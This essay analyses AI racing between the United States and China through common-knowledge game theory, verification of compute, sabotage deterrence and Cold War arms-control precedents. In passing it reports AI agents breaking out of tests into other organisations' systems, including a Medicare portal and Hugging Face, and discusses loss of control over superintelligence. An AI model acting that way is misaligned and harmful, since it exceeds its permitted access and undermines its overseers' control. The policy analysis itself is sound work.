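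Common knowledge is the end point of this chain, where everyone knows a fact, knows that the others know it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) shows why the extra levels matter with an example. Two diners at a barbecue both have sauce on their faces. Each can see the other's face but not her own, so each already knows that somebody is messy. The cook announces that at least one of them has sauce on her face and says he will keep ringing a bell until anyone who is messy has wiped it off. Nobody moves at the first ring, but both reach for a napkin at the second.

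Each diner reasons that if her own face were clean, the other would have seen no sauce and would have wiped her face at the first ring. Both already knew before the announcement that somebody was messy, but neither could be sure that the other knew it.

Let *K*₁(*A*) be the set of circumstances in which the first state knows *A*, and *K*₂(*A*) the same for the second. Mutual knowledge, *M*(*A*), is the overlap of the two sets. In *M*(*M*(*A*)), both states know that both know *A*. *A* is common knowledge only in circumstances that belong to *M*(*A*), *M*(*M*(*A*)), and so on without end.

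Nobody can think an endless series of thoughts, but the philosopher David Lewis argued in *Convention* (1969) that a public event can supply the whole series under three conditions. Everyone must have reason to believe that the event happened, the event must give everyone reason to believe that everyone else has reason to believe this too, and everyone must be able to draw the same conclusion from it. The levels then follow as implications that people could work out, whether or not anyone does.

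The economist Robert Aumann defined common knowledge mathematically in 1976, describing what a person knows by the possible situations she cannot tell apart. A fact is common knowledge if it holds in every situation she cannot rule out, in every situation the other person could not rule out if one of those were real, and so on. Aumann also proved that if two people start from the same assumptions, and their estimates of a probability are common knowledge, those estimates must be the same. So if one government puts the risk of disaster at 5% and another puts it at 30%, they may have started from different assumptions, or each may doubt that the other has given its real figure.

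A public statement creates common knowledge that it was made, but not necessarily that it was sincere. If two presidents stand side by side and promise to keep AI under human control, everyone knows that everyone heard the promise, but each president may still doubt that the other meant it.

### The last message

Governments that exchange private messages may still fail to build the same chain, for a reason Rubinstein (1989) showed in *The Electronic Mail Game*. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, two friends, Lizzi and Joanna, want a dinner cooked by their favourite chef. He works at branch A of a restaurant on 51% of days and at branch B on the rest. Meeting at the branch where he is working is worth 2 to each of them. Going to B alone is worth −4, because of a very high parking fee, and any other outcome is worth 0.

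Only Lizzi knows where the chef is. If he is at B, she sends an email, and their computers automatically confirm each message they receive, including confirmations. Suppose each message has a 1% chance of getting lost.

If Joanna receives nothing, the chef is almost certainly at A, so she goes there. Now suppose Lizzi has sent her email but received no confirmation. Either her email got lost, which had a 1% chance, or it arrived and the confirmation got lost, which had a 0.99% chance. The first is slightly more likely, and in that case Joanna is going to A. Going to B is the better choice for Lizzi only if she is at least two-thirds sure of meeting Joanna there, so she goes to A.

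Joanna can predict this. If she has received the email and confirmed it but heard nothing more, her confirmation is slightly more likely than not to have got lost, in which case Lizzi is going to A. So Joanna goes to A as well. The same argument applies after ten messages or a thousand, because whoever sent the last one cannot know that it arrived. The friends therefore miss dinner, even though both know that the chef is at B and want to meet him there.

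The same problem could stop governments from holding back. Suppose one of them discovers evidence that raises *C* from 2 to 2.5 for anyone who sees it, and sends it to its rival over a line that sometimes fails. If no confirmation comes back, the sender is just under 50% sure that the evidence arrived. It needs to be 63% sure that the rival will hold back, so it races. As with the friends, this gives the rival reason to race too, and the same reasoning applies to every further confirmation.

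If the evidence raised *C* to 2.6 instead, the sender would need only a 43% chance that its rival would hold back, and could hold back without a reply. A rival that had received the evidence would know this and could hold back too. Doubt about whether the last message arrived therefore blocks cooperation when a state needs more than even odds that its rival will hold back. More frightening evidence can remove the problem even if messages are no more likely to get through.

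### Managing with less than common knowledge

Rubinstein thought his result contradicted what people would expect, since two friends who had exchanged a few confirmations would surely go to B. Later work found conditions under which they can. Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson showed that if players lose something by sending messages or paying attention to them, long chains of confirmations disappear and a short exchange can be enough. The philosopher Harvey Lederman blames the assumption that the players have common certainty of each other's perfect rationality. If one player thinks it likely enough that the other will go to B even against her interest, they can meet there after a finite number of messages. Governments often have grounds for a similar belief, because a rival's generals may distrust new software and hold back whatever a strategist would recommend.

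Rivals can hold back without certainty. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet replaced common knowledge with common *p*-belief, which requires only beliefs held with at least probability *p*. At *C* = 2.5, restraint can be stable if each state is at least 63% sure that both see the danger, at least 63% sure that the other is this sure, and so on. Racing can also be stable, so the states still need some reason to expect restraint, such as a public agreement.

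A third party can help by telling both sides the same thing at the same time. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a mediator tells both players which game they are playing, so neither has to learn it from the other. If messages fail rarely enough, the players can cooperate with mutual knowledge alone. For AI, an international scientific panel that briefed both governments together would resemble this arrangement more closely than a warning from Washington to Beijing would.

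*Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) concludes that perfect coordination requires common knowledge. But perfect coordination matters less for governments halting dangerous training than for generals who must attack at the same moment and have no second chance. Two governments that stop a week apart lose very little, and each can restart if the other never stops.

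### Capability, fear, intention and conduct

Governments learn various things about their rivals, and it is easy to take evidence of one for evidence of another.

| What a state learns about its rival | What this tells it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: the rival's models are nearly as good as its own | A short delay could cost it the lead | Whether the rival wants to race |
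| Estimate of the danger: the rival sets *C* at 2.5 rather than 2 | The rival would hold back if it trusted others to | Whether it does trust them |
| Intention: the rival's leader has decided to hold back | The rival's policy today | Whether its companies and armed forces will obey, and for how long |
| Conduct: the rival ran no forbidden training this year | What it did where anyone could look | What it did elsewhere, and what it will do next year |

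A huge new data centre shows capability, but an anxious government may take it as proof of an intention to dominate, although the owner may only want to sell chatbots. The articles in which Chinese officers worry about unreliable AI are evidence of how dangerous those officers think it is, but not of how their army behaves.

A state deciding whether to hold back at *C* = 2.5 most needs to know how its rival will act, because the 63% refers to the rival's conduct. The rival's fears and intentions matter as clues to that conduct. Knowing the rival's capability, by contrast, changes how much the state expects to gain by cutting corners, and researchers disagree about whether this is good or bad.

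### Does it help to know how strong a rival is?

In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, more information about capability raises the risk if rivals are hostile enough, because teams that know they are nearly level take hardly any precautions.

Teams take more care when they don't know how capable they or their rivals are. Suppose neither of two teams knows even its own capability, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If a team raises its safety *s* by a tiny amount *δ*, its expected payoff rises by about *δ*/2, because it expects to win half the time. But the extra care also makes it lose the race with probability *δ*, and each such loss reduces its expected payoff by *se*, where *e* is the enmity. The two effects balance when *s* = 1/(2*e*). At an enmity of 1, both teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%, compared with 67% when all capabilities are public.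 At an enmity of 0.4, they take full precautions and the risk falls from 35% to zero.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, largely contradicts this apparently strong argument for secrecy. It finds public information less risky than private information, in which each state knows only its own capability, except when races are highly decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance makes victory very likely.

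An earlier draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), traces the disagreement to two assumptions. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the slightest lead always wins. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, luck also matters, because one technical approach may fail and another may work unexpectedly well. A common formula for this gives the leader a probability of winning of 1/(1 + e^(−*mL*)), where *L* is its lead and *m* is the decisiveness. With a lead of 0.05, the leader wins 62% of the time if *m* is 10 and 99% of the time if *m* is 100. Armstrong and colleagues' race is the extreme case where *m* is infinite.

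When two states learn how their capabilities compare, they may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. The second effect is stronger when small leads are decisive. When luck matters more, cutting corners raises the chance of winning by less, and most states that know where they stand respond by investing more in safety. States that don't know where they stand still take large risks, because each may think it is in a close race.

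The other assumption is about who can cause a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner's carelessness can cause one. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's system do harm too, and find that a race is more dangerous when more of the risk comes from the loser, regardless of what the states know. Losers tend to be weaker competitors that take less care over safety, and when safety depends on everyone's efforts, each state is tempted to leave the work to others.

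The result that applies probably depends on how decisive the contest is. If the first superintelligence decided the contest outright, publishing an exact ranking of American and Chinese laboratories could be harmful. Armies that compete over drones and targeting software for years seem closer to the less decisive case, in which knowing more usually helps. Neither model covers a state that misreads the evidence, and outsiders already judge AI capability badly.

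Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, considers this uncertainty the main danger. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the think tank RAND, she argues that a long period of doubt about rivals' progress would invite miscalculation. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most valuable work as well as people can. Kreps thinks a faster, more open race to build it might be more stable because everyone would know what to expect. Miles Brundage objects in the same volume that speed itself leads companies and countries to cut corners. Kreps's argument supports openness better than it supports haste, since a slower race could also be open. But competition makes openness harder to maintain, as Anthropic's redactions show.

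### When awareness makes a rival more dangerous

Understanding what AI could do may also make a state more dangerous. Supporters of an American crash programme to build superintelligence assume that the first state to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that the programme would be extremely dangerous.

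A technology that could defeat any army could presumably also disable a rival's nuclear deterrent. China or Russia would then have reason to see an American project as a threat to its survival and to stop it before it was finished. A full nuclear attack would be suicidal, but a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres and chip factories might seem less risky than letting the project finish. A rival that understood the project more clearly would therefore have a stronger motive to attack.

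Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might escape this danger. Its rivals might not have noticed the importance of superintelligence, but then there would be no race to win. It might keep the project secret, but that is unlikely for something that needs so many chips, power stations and researchers. Or its rivals might let the project continue because they expected to win, which would require a very close race with no time to spare for safety. Espionage makes matters worse, because rivals who can steal the work will keep up, while those who can't will have more reason to attack.

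Rivals also risk losing control of the systems they build. Katzke and Futerman add that whoever controlled such a system would have overwhelming power over fellow citizens as well as foreign armies, which could end American democracy. They argue that these dangers make the contest a trust game.

One objection is that superintelligence may not give anyone a decisive advantage. In the same RAND collection, James Fearon argues that nuclear deterrents would survive, partly because no state could test a first strike under realistic conditions and because countermeasures such as decoys could protect them. This doesn't refute Katzke and Futerman's conclusion, which is conditional, but it does make it less relevant in practice. States that expect a smaller advantage have less reason to start a war over it and may keep competing as usual. However, as Karl Mueller's chapter stresses, leaders act on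 what they believe, so a mistaken fear of a first strike could still lead to war.

Katzke and Futerman may also overestimate how easily states could trust each other. They claim that the better mutual restraint is than a mutual race, the less confident a state needs to be that its rival will hold back. Their illustrative payoffs, read in the way their argument requires, give each state 10 for mutual restraint and 1 for a mutual race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival 0, so a state needs only 11% confidence. But in the two-state example at *C* = 2.5, a state needs 63% confidence even though mutual restraint is also far better than a mutual race, at 0.5 against −0.33. The required confidence depends on how much a state would gain by racing alone and lose by holding back alone, and how bad a mutual race would be does not determine either.

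In another of their examples, holding back requires much more trust. The United States thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence, so building one carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. If it doesn't build one, it believes there is a 20% chance that China will, which it considers just as bad. It therefore builds, and would hold back only if it were at least 90% sure that China would hold back too. This example leaves out war and the threat to democracy, which Katzke and Futerman rely on to reverse the decision. But a president who expected to control the system personally might not see concentrated power as a danger.

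They also suggest that two states could build trust just by showing each other that they are rational. But the rival that set *C* at 2 was perfectly rational, and it still raced because it considered a disaster less terrible.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang accept that a bid for superintelligence would provoke attacks, and try to use that threat to create stability. They propose "mutual assured AI malfunction", under which a state that tries to dominate others through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The name deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, the threat of nuclear retaliation. Rivals might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and end with physical strikes on data centres. The three also recommend making the steps of escalation clear and building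 data centres away from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people.

Deterrence has an advantage over trust because it can restrain a government that doesn't fear its own AI. The rival that sets *C* at 2 only slightly prefers racing alone (0.55) to mutual restraint (0.5). If successful sabotage would leave it with a safe loss, worth 0, a chance of success just above 9% is enough to make it prefer mutual restraint.

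That calculation assumes that saboteurs leave a restrained state alone. Suppose a racing state faces a 20% chance of successful sabotage, which reduces the value of racing to 0.44. If a restrained state faces more than a 12% chance of being successfully sabotaged by mistake, restraint is worth less than 0.44 and the threat no longer deters racing. Deterrence therefore requires much of the same information about rivals' conduct as trust does.

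Rivals would find it hard to tell when one of them was making a bid for dominance. Everyone can recognise a nuclear explosion, but ordinary commercial progress could turn into such a bid without crossing any visible line. Companies improve models through better algorithms as well as larger data centres, and satellites can detect only the data centres. Destroying a data centre may accomplish little if the developer has copied the model elsewhere. A threat of sabotage would also encourage states to bury and scatter their facilities, which would make their conduct harder to observe.

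Mueller notes that covert attacks are difficult to attribute. This helps a saboteur who wants to avoid a war, but it weakens any threat to punish sabotage. It would also make accidents more dangerous, because a government expecting sabotage might blame its rival when a faulty component ruins a training run. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang can reply that states already have the means and the motive to sabotage each other, so agreeing on limits is better than ignoring the possibility. That is a good argument for discussing limits, but weaker support for the belief that the threat of sabotage would keep the peace, because nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while their proposal depends on attacking first.

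A bargain could restrain a rival with less risk of war. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022) models a bargain in which the leader of a technology race shares some of its discoveries and the laggard gives up one dangerous line of research. Money would not work as well, because the laggard could take a single payment and keep racing, while a leader making regular payments would stop paying once it was too far ahead to catch. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks the deal. When the rewards for coming first are high, the bargain works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large, but it can survive imperfect monitoring by both sides.

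Such a deal between the United States and China would conflict with American chip policy and with the widespread American belief that being ahead in AI protects the country. Sharing methods for containing AI agents would be easier to justify than sharing methods for training them, but the country that is behind might consider this too little in return for staying there.

### Making awareness believable

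A signal is persuasive if a state that didn't fear AI would be unlikely to send it. Suppose, for illustration, that a government thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival sees the danger. A worried rival would give a speech about human control 90% of the time and an unworried one 80% of the time, so hearing one raises the estimate to only 43%. A worried rival might halt a leading domestic developer for several months 50% of the time and an unworried one 10% of the time, so a halt would raise the estimate to 77%. That is above the 63% needed at *C* = 2.5 if worried rivals can be expected to hold back.

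A long pause would also give an unworried rival time to catch up, so a government might prefer to take smaller steps and wait for a response to each.

Scientists can find some common ground before their governments do. Since 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have brought together senior Chinese and Western researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on red lines that AI systems should not cross, including copying or improving themselves without human approval and helping people build weapons of mass destruction. Participants called for research into verification in Venice later that year, and met again in Shanghai in 2025.

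These meetings give both countries experts who use the same terms and know each other's views. They are weaker evidence of what the governments think, because the organisers invite people who already worry about AI safety, and a professor's signature doesn't bind a ministry or an army. A Chinese official who reads an IDAIS statement learns that some prominent American scientists are afraid, but he probably knew that already. The dialogues become more useful if participants also advise their leaders, and if each government knows that the other's leaders have heard the same advice.

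Test results can show more than statements, especially if the other side can repeat the test. American testers can download many Chinese models to do this, but Chinese testers cannot download the leading American ones. Sharing results also reveals information about capability, which could be harmful in a close and decisive race. Governments could reduce that problem by sharing how a containment system failed but not how well the model performs at other tasks.

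The best results to share may be the ones that leave little room for interpretation. Lederman's sceptical argument about common knowledge shows why. Two people see a toy boat with a mast 300 centimetres tall. For all the first can tell, the mast looks 299 centimetres tall to the second, who might then think it looks 298 to the first. The reasoning continues in this way until neither can claim common knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 centimetres. The Stanford Encyclopedia also gives the philosopher Daniel Immerman's reply that the chain breaks if both people know that no masts exist within some range of heights. The same doubts can build up between governments over an estimate that a model has a 30% chance of causing a disaster, but not over whether an agent got out of its test and into another company's computers, provided both sides can examine the records.

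### Checking what the chips are doing

Verification gives evidence of conduct, and Katzke and Futerman are right that imperfect checks can support restraint. How imperfect they can be depends on how much a state already trusts its rival. Suppose a state is 50% sure that its rival is holding back, and that inspectors clear an honest rival 95% of the time and catch a cheat 60% of the time. After a clean inspection, the state can be 70% sure, which is enough for it to hold back at *C* = 2.5. If it had started out only 30% sure, the inspectors would have to catch about 76% of cheats for a clean inspection to be enough.

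Most proposals focus on computing power, because training the most capable models takes many specialised chips, which use a lot of electricity. Satellites can find large data centres, and only a few companies make the chips. Finding out what the chips are doing without seeing a company's secrets is harder. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a record of the model they are training. The developer would keep a log of the whole run, and inspectors would check that the log could have produced the saved records. Governments would also track chip sales to stop anyone from building a hidden stock.

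Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a cheat used 1% of its declared chips for forbidden training, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of those chips 95% of the time, by the same arithmetic as the 3/*n* rule for testing weapons. But checking declared chips, however many, will not uncover a secret data centre. Katzke and Futerman suggest combining technical methods with outside auditors and whistleblowers, so that a cheat has to get past all of them.

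*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to verify compliance, some of which use security features in chips, separate monitoring devices or staff who report violations. Many still need development, and no rival governments are known to have tried such a system on each other's data centres.

Secrecy is the main political obstacle. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Katzke and Futerman discuss, argue that arms control is rare because monitoring good enough to prove compliance often reveals too much about a state's forces. The problem is worst for technologies that are used throughout the economy and whose military and civilian uses look alike. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would avoid this problem because the project would stand out and nobody would depend on the system yet.

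Vaynman is less hopeful about AI in general. In the RAND collection, she and Tristan Volpe place it in a "dead zone" for arms control because inspectors would need access to military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisable, perhaps through distinct hardware or watermarks that others can check. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to markets, but armies have good reasons to make their systems hard to distinguish from others.

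Technical change could also weaken Katzke and Futerman's more hopeful case. They acknowledge that verification would become harder if developers could train a superintelligence across many scattered sites, or with far fewer chips. Commercial laboratories already use enormous data centres for models they sell, so inspectors could not identify a forbidden project by size alone. Much of the military AI that worries testers, such as software that recommends targets to an army, needs no such data centre, so inspectors could account for every large training run in a country and still miss it.

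## How did earlier rivals act on a shared danger?

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could not see inside each other's weapons laboratories either, yet they signed several agreements about shared dangers. Four cases from 1962 to 1972 show what revealed a danger, how each side learned that the other recognised it, what they agreed and whether their behaviour changed. The agreements on communication, accidents and ships at sea worked within limits, but the Soviet Union secretly broke the one that banned a whole class of weapons.

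### A line between two capitals

The United States and the Soviet Union knew before 1962 that a misunderstanding could start a nuclear war. Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, which reproduces a State Department history, describes a 1954 Soviet proposal for safeguards against surprise attack. In April 1962 the United States proposed fast, reliable communications between heads of government. The Soviet Union also proposed better communications in July, but only as part of a plan for complete disarmament. The two governments still had no such link when the Cuban missile crisis began three months later.

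The 1962 crisis over Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba showed how dangerous slow communication between Washington and Moscow was. Washington took almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and a tougher message arrived before officials had finished their reply. Both leaders had experienced the delay, so neither had to convince the other that it mattered. In December, the United States suggested treating a direct communications link separately from other proposals. On 20 June 1963, less than eight months after the crisis, the two governments signed an agreement to set up the link.

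The hotline consisted of teletype machines, a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a back-up radio circuit through Tangier. Each government had to keep its end running and deliver messages promptly to its leader. The agreement did not limit any weapons, and Kennedy (1963) called it "a limited but practical step forward".

The two governments used the hotline. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the United States explained its fleet movements over it so that the Soviet Union would not misread them. Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* reports that Barack Obama used it in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin against interfering in the American election through hacking. Nobody can know whether the 1967 war would have spread without the hotline. The hotline did not slow the arms race, since the Soviet stockpile grew from about 4,000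 warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in 1986.

### Locks, accidents and false alarms

The United States also worried about its own weapons. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over North Carolina, and one of the two hydrogen bombs that fell from it came close to exploding. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered permissive action links, locks that keep anyone without the right code from arming a nuclear weapon, for American weapons in Europe. That December, John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar.

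McNaughton's speech shared the idea of putting locks on nuclear weapons, but not the design. Engineers later built locks deep inside the warhead, and explaining those in detail could have revealed how the warhead worked. The Soviet Union developed its own controls, but the speech may have had little influence on that, because the Soviet government feared disobedient officers and already had good reason to want locks.

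The two governments discussed accidents more directly in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which began in 1969. In May 1970 the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, pointed his Soviet counterpart, Vladimir Semenov, to a statement by the US defence secretary, Melvin Laird. Laird had told a Senate subcommittee that launching missiles on warning, before any enemy warhead had landed, was a very dangerous strategy. Smith said he would welcome a similar Soviet statement. This frankness had limits, since Washington had told its delegation to reword a draft that might have implied joint systems against accidental launches.

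According to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, early sessions showed that both sides were concerned about accidental war, so they set up special working groups. The agreement they signed on 30 September 1971 has four main duties. Each side must

- maintain its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use, and improve them "as it deems necessary"
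- notify the other immediately of an unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war
- notify the other immediately if its warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if something interferes with those systems, when this could lead to war
- announce in advance any missile launch that will go beyond its own territory in the other's direction.

Neither side could inspect the other's safeguards, so each learned only what the other chose to report. On 26 September 1983 Soviet satellites wrongly reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, and the outside world heard about it only in the 1990s. The agreement arguably required the Soviet Union to tell the United States about the incident, but doing so would have exposed a fault in its early-warning system. The requirement to give notice of missile launches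 was easier to honour, because the other side would see the missile anyway.

### Rules for ships

The American and Soviet navies could each see the other taking risks at sea. Their crews followed and buzzed each other, and their ships sometimes collided, as the US destroyer *Walker* did with two Soviet ships on consecutive days in May 1967. The United States proposed talks in 1968 after several collisions and unsafe flights, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, which draws on the historian David Winkler. Remarks later published by the Naval History and Heritage Command describe a shared fear that an accident between heavily armed ships could lead to a world war.

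The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement on 25 May 1972, during Richard Nixon's summit with Leonid Brezhnev in Moscow (Winkler, 2022, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*). John Warner negotiated it for the United States. The agreement bars crews from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, and requires them to keep clear enough to avoid collisions. The navies warn each other of dangerous exercises and meet every year to review complaints.

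The two sides wanted the agreement for different reasons. In *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016), an American participant says his side considered it technical, while the Soviet navy also valued it politically, because dealing directly with the US Navy set the Soviet navy apart from the other Soviet services. Personal contact also helped. Lost luggage had played a part in the first productive review. When Vice Admiral Weinel next landed in Moscow, Soviet officers checked their watches and proudly gave him his bags about four minutes later.

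Historians disagree about how much the agreement changed. Winkler's book *Incidents at Sea* lists over 300 reportable incidents since 1972 involving American ships and the Soviet, Russian or Chinese navies, according to a review by Bogart. That is about seven a year up to 2016, when the book ends. Bogart thinks the agreement reduced tension, and a review in a US Air Force journal credits it with helping to keep the Cold War from becoming open war. Yuan Zhang, a historian at Wuhan University, argued at the Wilson Center that it only changed the form of the confrontation. Both views could be right, since crews can spy on each other just as much while taking fewer risks with their ships.

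The agreement worked best where each side could see what the other was doing. It did not cover submerged submarines, and an American and a Russian submarine collided in the Barents Sea as late as 1993. It also did not stop deliberate provocation. The Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) describes Russian aircraft buzzing the US destroyer *Donald Cook* in the Black Sea in 2014.

### The treaty that the Soviet Union broke

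The Biological Weapons Convention required much more, banning the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. No single frightening event led to it. Nixon gave up the American programme in November 1969, partly because the weapons had doubtful military value and poorer states might copy them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the convention in April 1972, and it took effect in 1975.

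The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soon after signing, the Soviet government created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that hid much of a growing weapons programme. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme at its height.

In April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores, which killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a leak and asked for an explanation, but could not prove it. Stronger evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain. He had headed an institute in Biopreparat, part of the Soviet biological weapons programme. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme in 1992.

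Soviet officials who suspected that the Americans were cheating too had a reason to continue their own violations. The United States had given up its weapons, but the former US diplomat Raymond Garthoff has argued that American intelligence may then have strengthened the suspicion by using a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of secret weapons work.

| Case | What made the danger visible | How each side learned that the other saw it | What they agreed | What changed |
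|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Slow messages in the Cuban crisis | Both had proposed a link and lived through the delay | A direct line for emergencies | Leaders used it in later crises |
| Nuclear accidents, 1971 | Accidents and fear of false alarms | A public speech, then private talks | Safeguards and notices | Launch notices became routine, but a false alarm stayed secret |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Collisions and dangerous flights | Both navies were present | Rules for ships and aircraft, with yearly reviews | Incidents continued under agreed rules |
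| Biological weapons, 1972 | Expert warnings | Public statements and negotiation | A complete ban without inspectors | The Soviet Union expanded its programme |

### Why the modest agreements were easier to keep

The hotline, the accident notices and the naval rules did not require either side to stop competing. In the two-state game used earlier, if misunderstandings lower each state's payoff by 0.1 whatever the two choose, a hotline that halves this loss raises each state's payoff by 0.05 in all four outcomes. Both gain, but their reasons to race or hold back stay the same. A state can therefore want a hotline even if it is determined to win the race.

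A government gains very little by ignoring its own hotline, but a state that obeys a weapons ban may lose to one that cheats. By cheating, the Soviet Union could gain a weapon that its rival had given up, and for years it expected not to get caught.

Hotlines could in theory make joining a race more attractive by reducing the harm from misunderstandings, an effect known as risk compensation. If a disaster's harm *C* is 2.5, joining a race is worth −0.33 and standing aside −0.38. If misunderstandings are a danger only when both states race, and do each of them 0.1 of harm, the value of joining falls to −0.43 and a state does better to stand aside. A hotline that reduced this harm to 0.02 would raise the value of joining to −0.35 and make it the better choice again. This could have happened in 1963 only if fear of misunderstandings had been holding the arms race back. It probably had not been,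 since both sides were already building weapons quickly.

### What a sentence can do

On 21 November 1985, at the end of a summit in Geneva, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised not to seek military superiority, though neither gave up any weapons by making the declaration. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* reports that Reagan had expressed a similar view about nuclear war in 1982. The joint declaration showed publicly that each leader had heard the other accept this view, a step towards common knowledge even if each still doubted the other's sincerity.

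Officials could then build on that sentence. The U.S. Department of State's *Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* records that the leaders agreed at the same summit to have experts study centres for reducing the risk of war. Warner, by then a senator, was among those who had pressed for them. The resulting agreement of September 1987 repeats the sentence in its preamble, and the centres opened in April 1988. They exchange routine notices, including the missile launch notices promised in 1971 and 1972, while the hotline is used for crises.

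Mint also credits the declaration with helping create the conditions for treaties that cut weapons. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 eliminated 2,692 missiles, and inspectors from each country checked the other's compliance. But Gorbachev also wanted to cut military spending because the Soviet economy was weak. And a 1986 summit at Reykjavik collapsed over American missile defence, even though both leaders had already accepted the declaration. The declaration probably made later agreements easier to defend at home but did not make either side accept them.

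In January 2022 the leaders of the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later, and within days Putin put his nuclear forces on a higher state of alert.

Trump, Xi and Putin reaffirmed the sentence in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, at the first meeting of all three. The text appears in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) and in the White House's *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), published the same day. The nuclear sentence is in the last of four points, after UN reform, fuel supplies and limits on international courts. The leaders also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but did not repeat the 1985 promise about superiority.

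Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* notes that the declaration set no deadline or format for the dialogue. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, had expired in February, and China has long resisted joint reductions because its arsenal is much smaller. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting*, write that the declaration came at the end of a three-day trip to Asia that brought Trump few concrete successes. Xi also called for open channels and "mechanisms to prevent and manage crises", according to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*. If officials build such mechanisms, the sentence will have had some of the effect it had after 1985, but on its own it is very weak evidence of how any of the three would act in a crisis.

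Gulf News reports that the leaders also pledged closer cooperation on AI, but the declaration does not mention it. An AI version of the 1985 statement would have to be that nobody can win an AI race. Xi and Trump's promise to keep AI under human control is much weaker, because a government can believe in human control and still expect to win. Trump's remark to the United Nations that "whoever wins SI" wins is close to the opposite of what Reagan and Gorbachev said.

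### Do the same conditions hold for AI?

The agreements that worked followed events that both sides had seen for themselves. China could read public reports of the break-in at Hugging Face, but American AI agents had attacked an American-based company, and no Chinese leader had to make a decision under pressure because of it. If an AI agent entered a Chinese government network by accident, the incident would be closer to a collision at sea, since both governments would have to work out quickly whether it was an attack.

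Two governments owned the weapons and ships that these agreements covered. AI has more actors, and the most important are companies. When OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal, the Australian government did not know until the company emailed it. A promise by Washington to warn Beijing immediately does little good if an American developer takes weeks to notice a breach. Open-weight models add users whom neither government can identify. Still, only a few developers build the most capable models, so an agreement limited to those could have a manageable number of participants.

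The visibility of AI hardware is only a limited help in verifying an agreement. Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show what it is being used to train. A Biopreparat laboratory posed a similar problem, because the same equipment could make vaccines or weapons. Some military uses of AI are easier to observe, such as a drone flying too close to a foreign ship. Rules for such encounters could follow the 1972 naval agreement, because the other side would see a violation without having to inspect any software.

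AI developers can share safety methods without revealing capability, as was possible with the locks. A developer can explain that it stops a suspicious process after 30 minutes without describing how it trained the model. Explaining exactly how an agent escaped is riskier, because it may show attackers a flaw that other companies have not fixed. The developer might have to share the general lesson first and the technical report after the flaw is fixed.

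For AI, the historical record therefore supports emergency contacts, notices and rules for encounters much more strongly than an unverified ban. The 1987 missile treaty shows that rivals can go further when inspectors can count the missiles each side destroys, but nobody can count copies of an AI model in that way.
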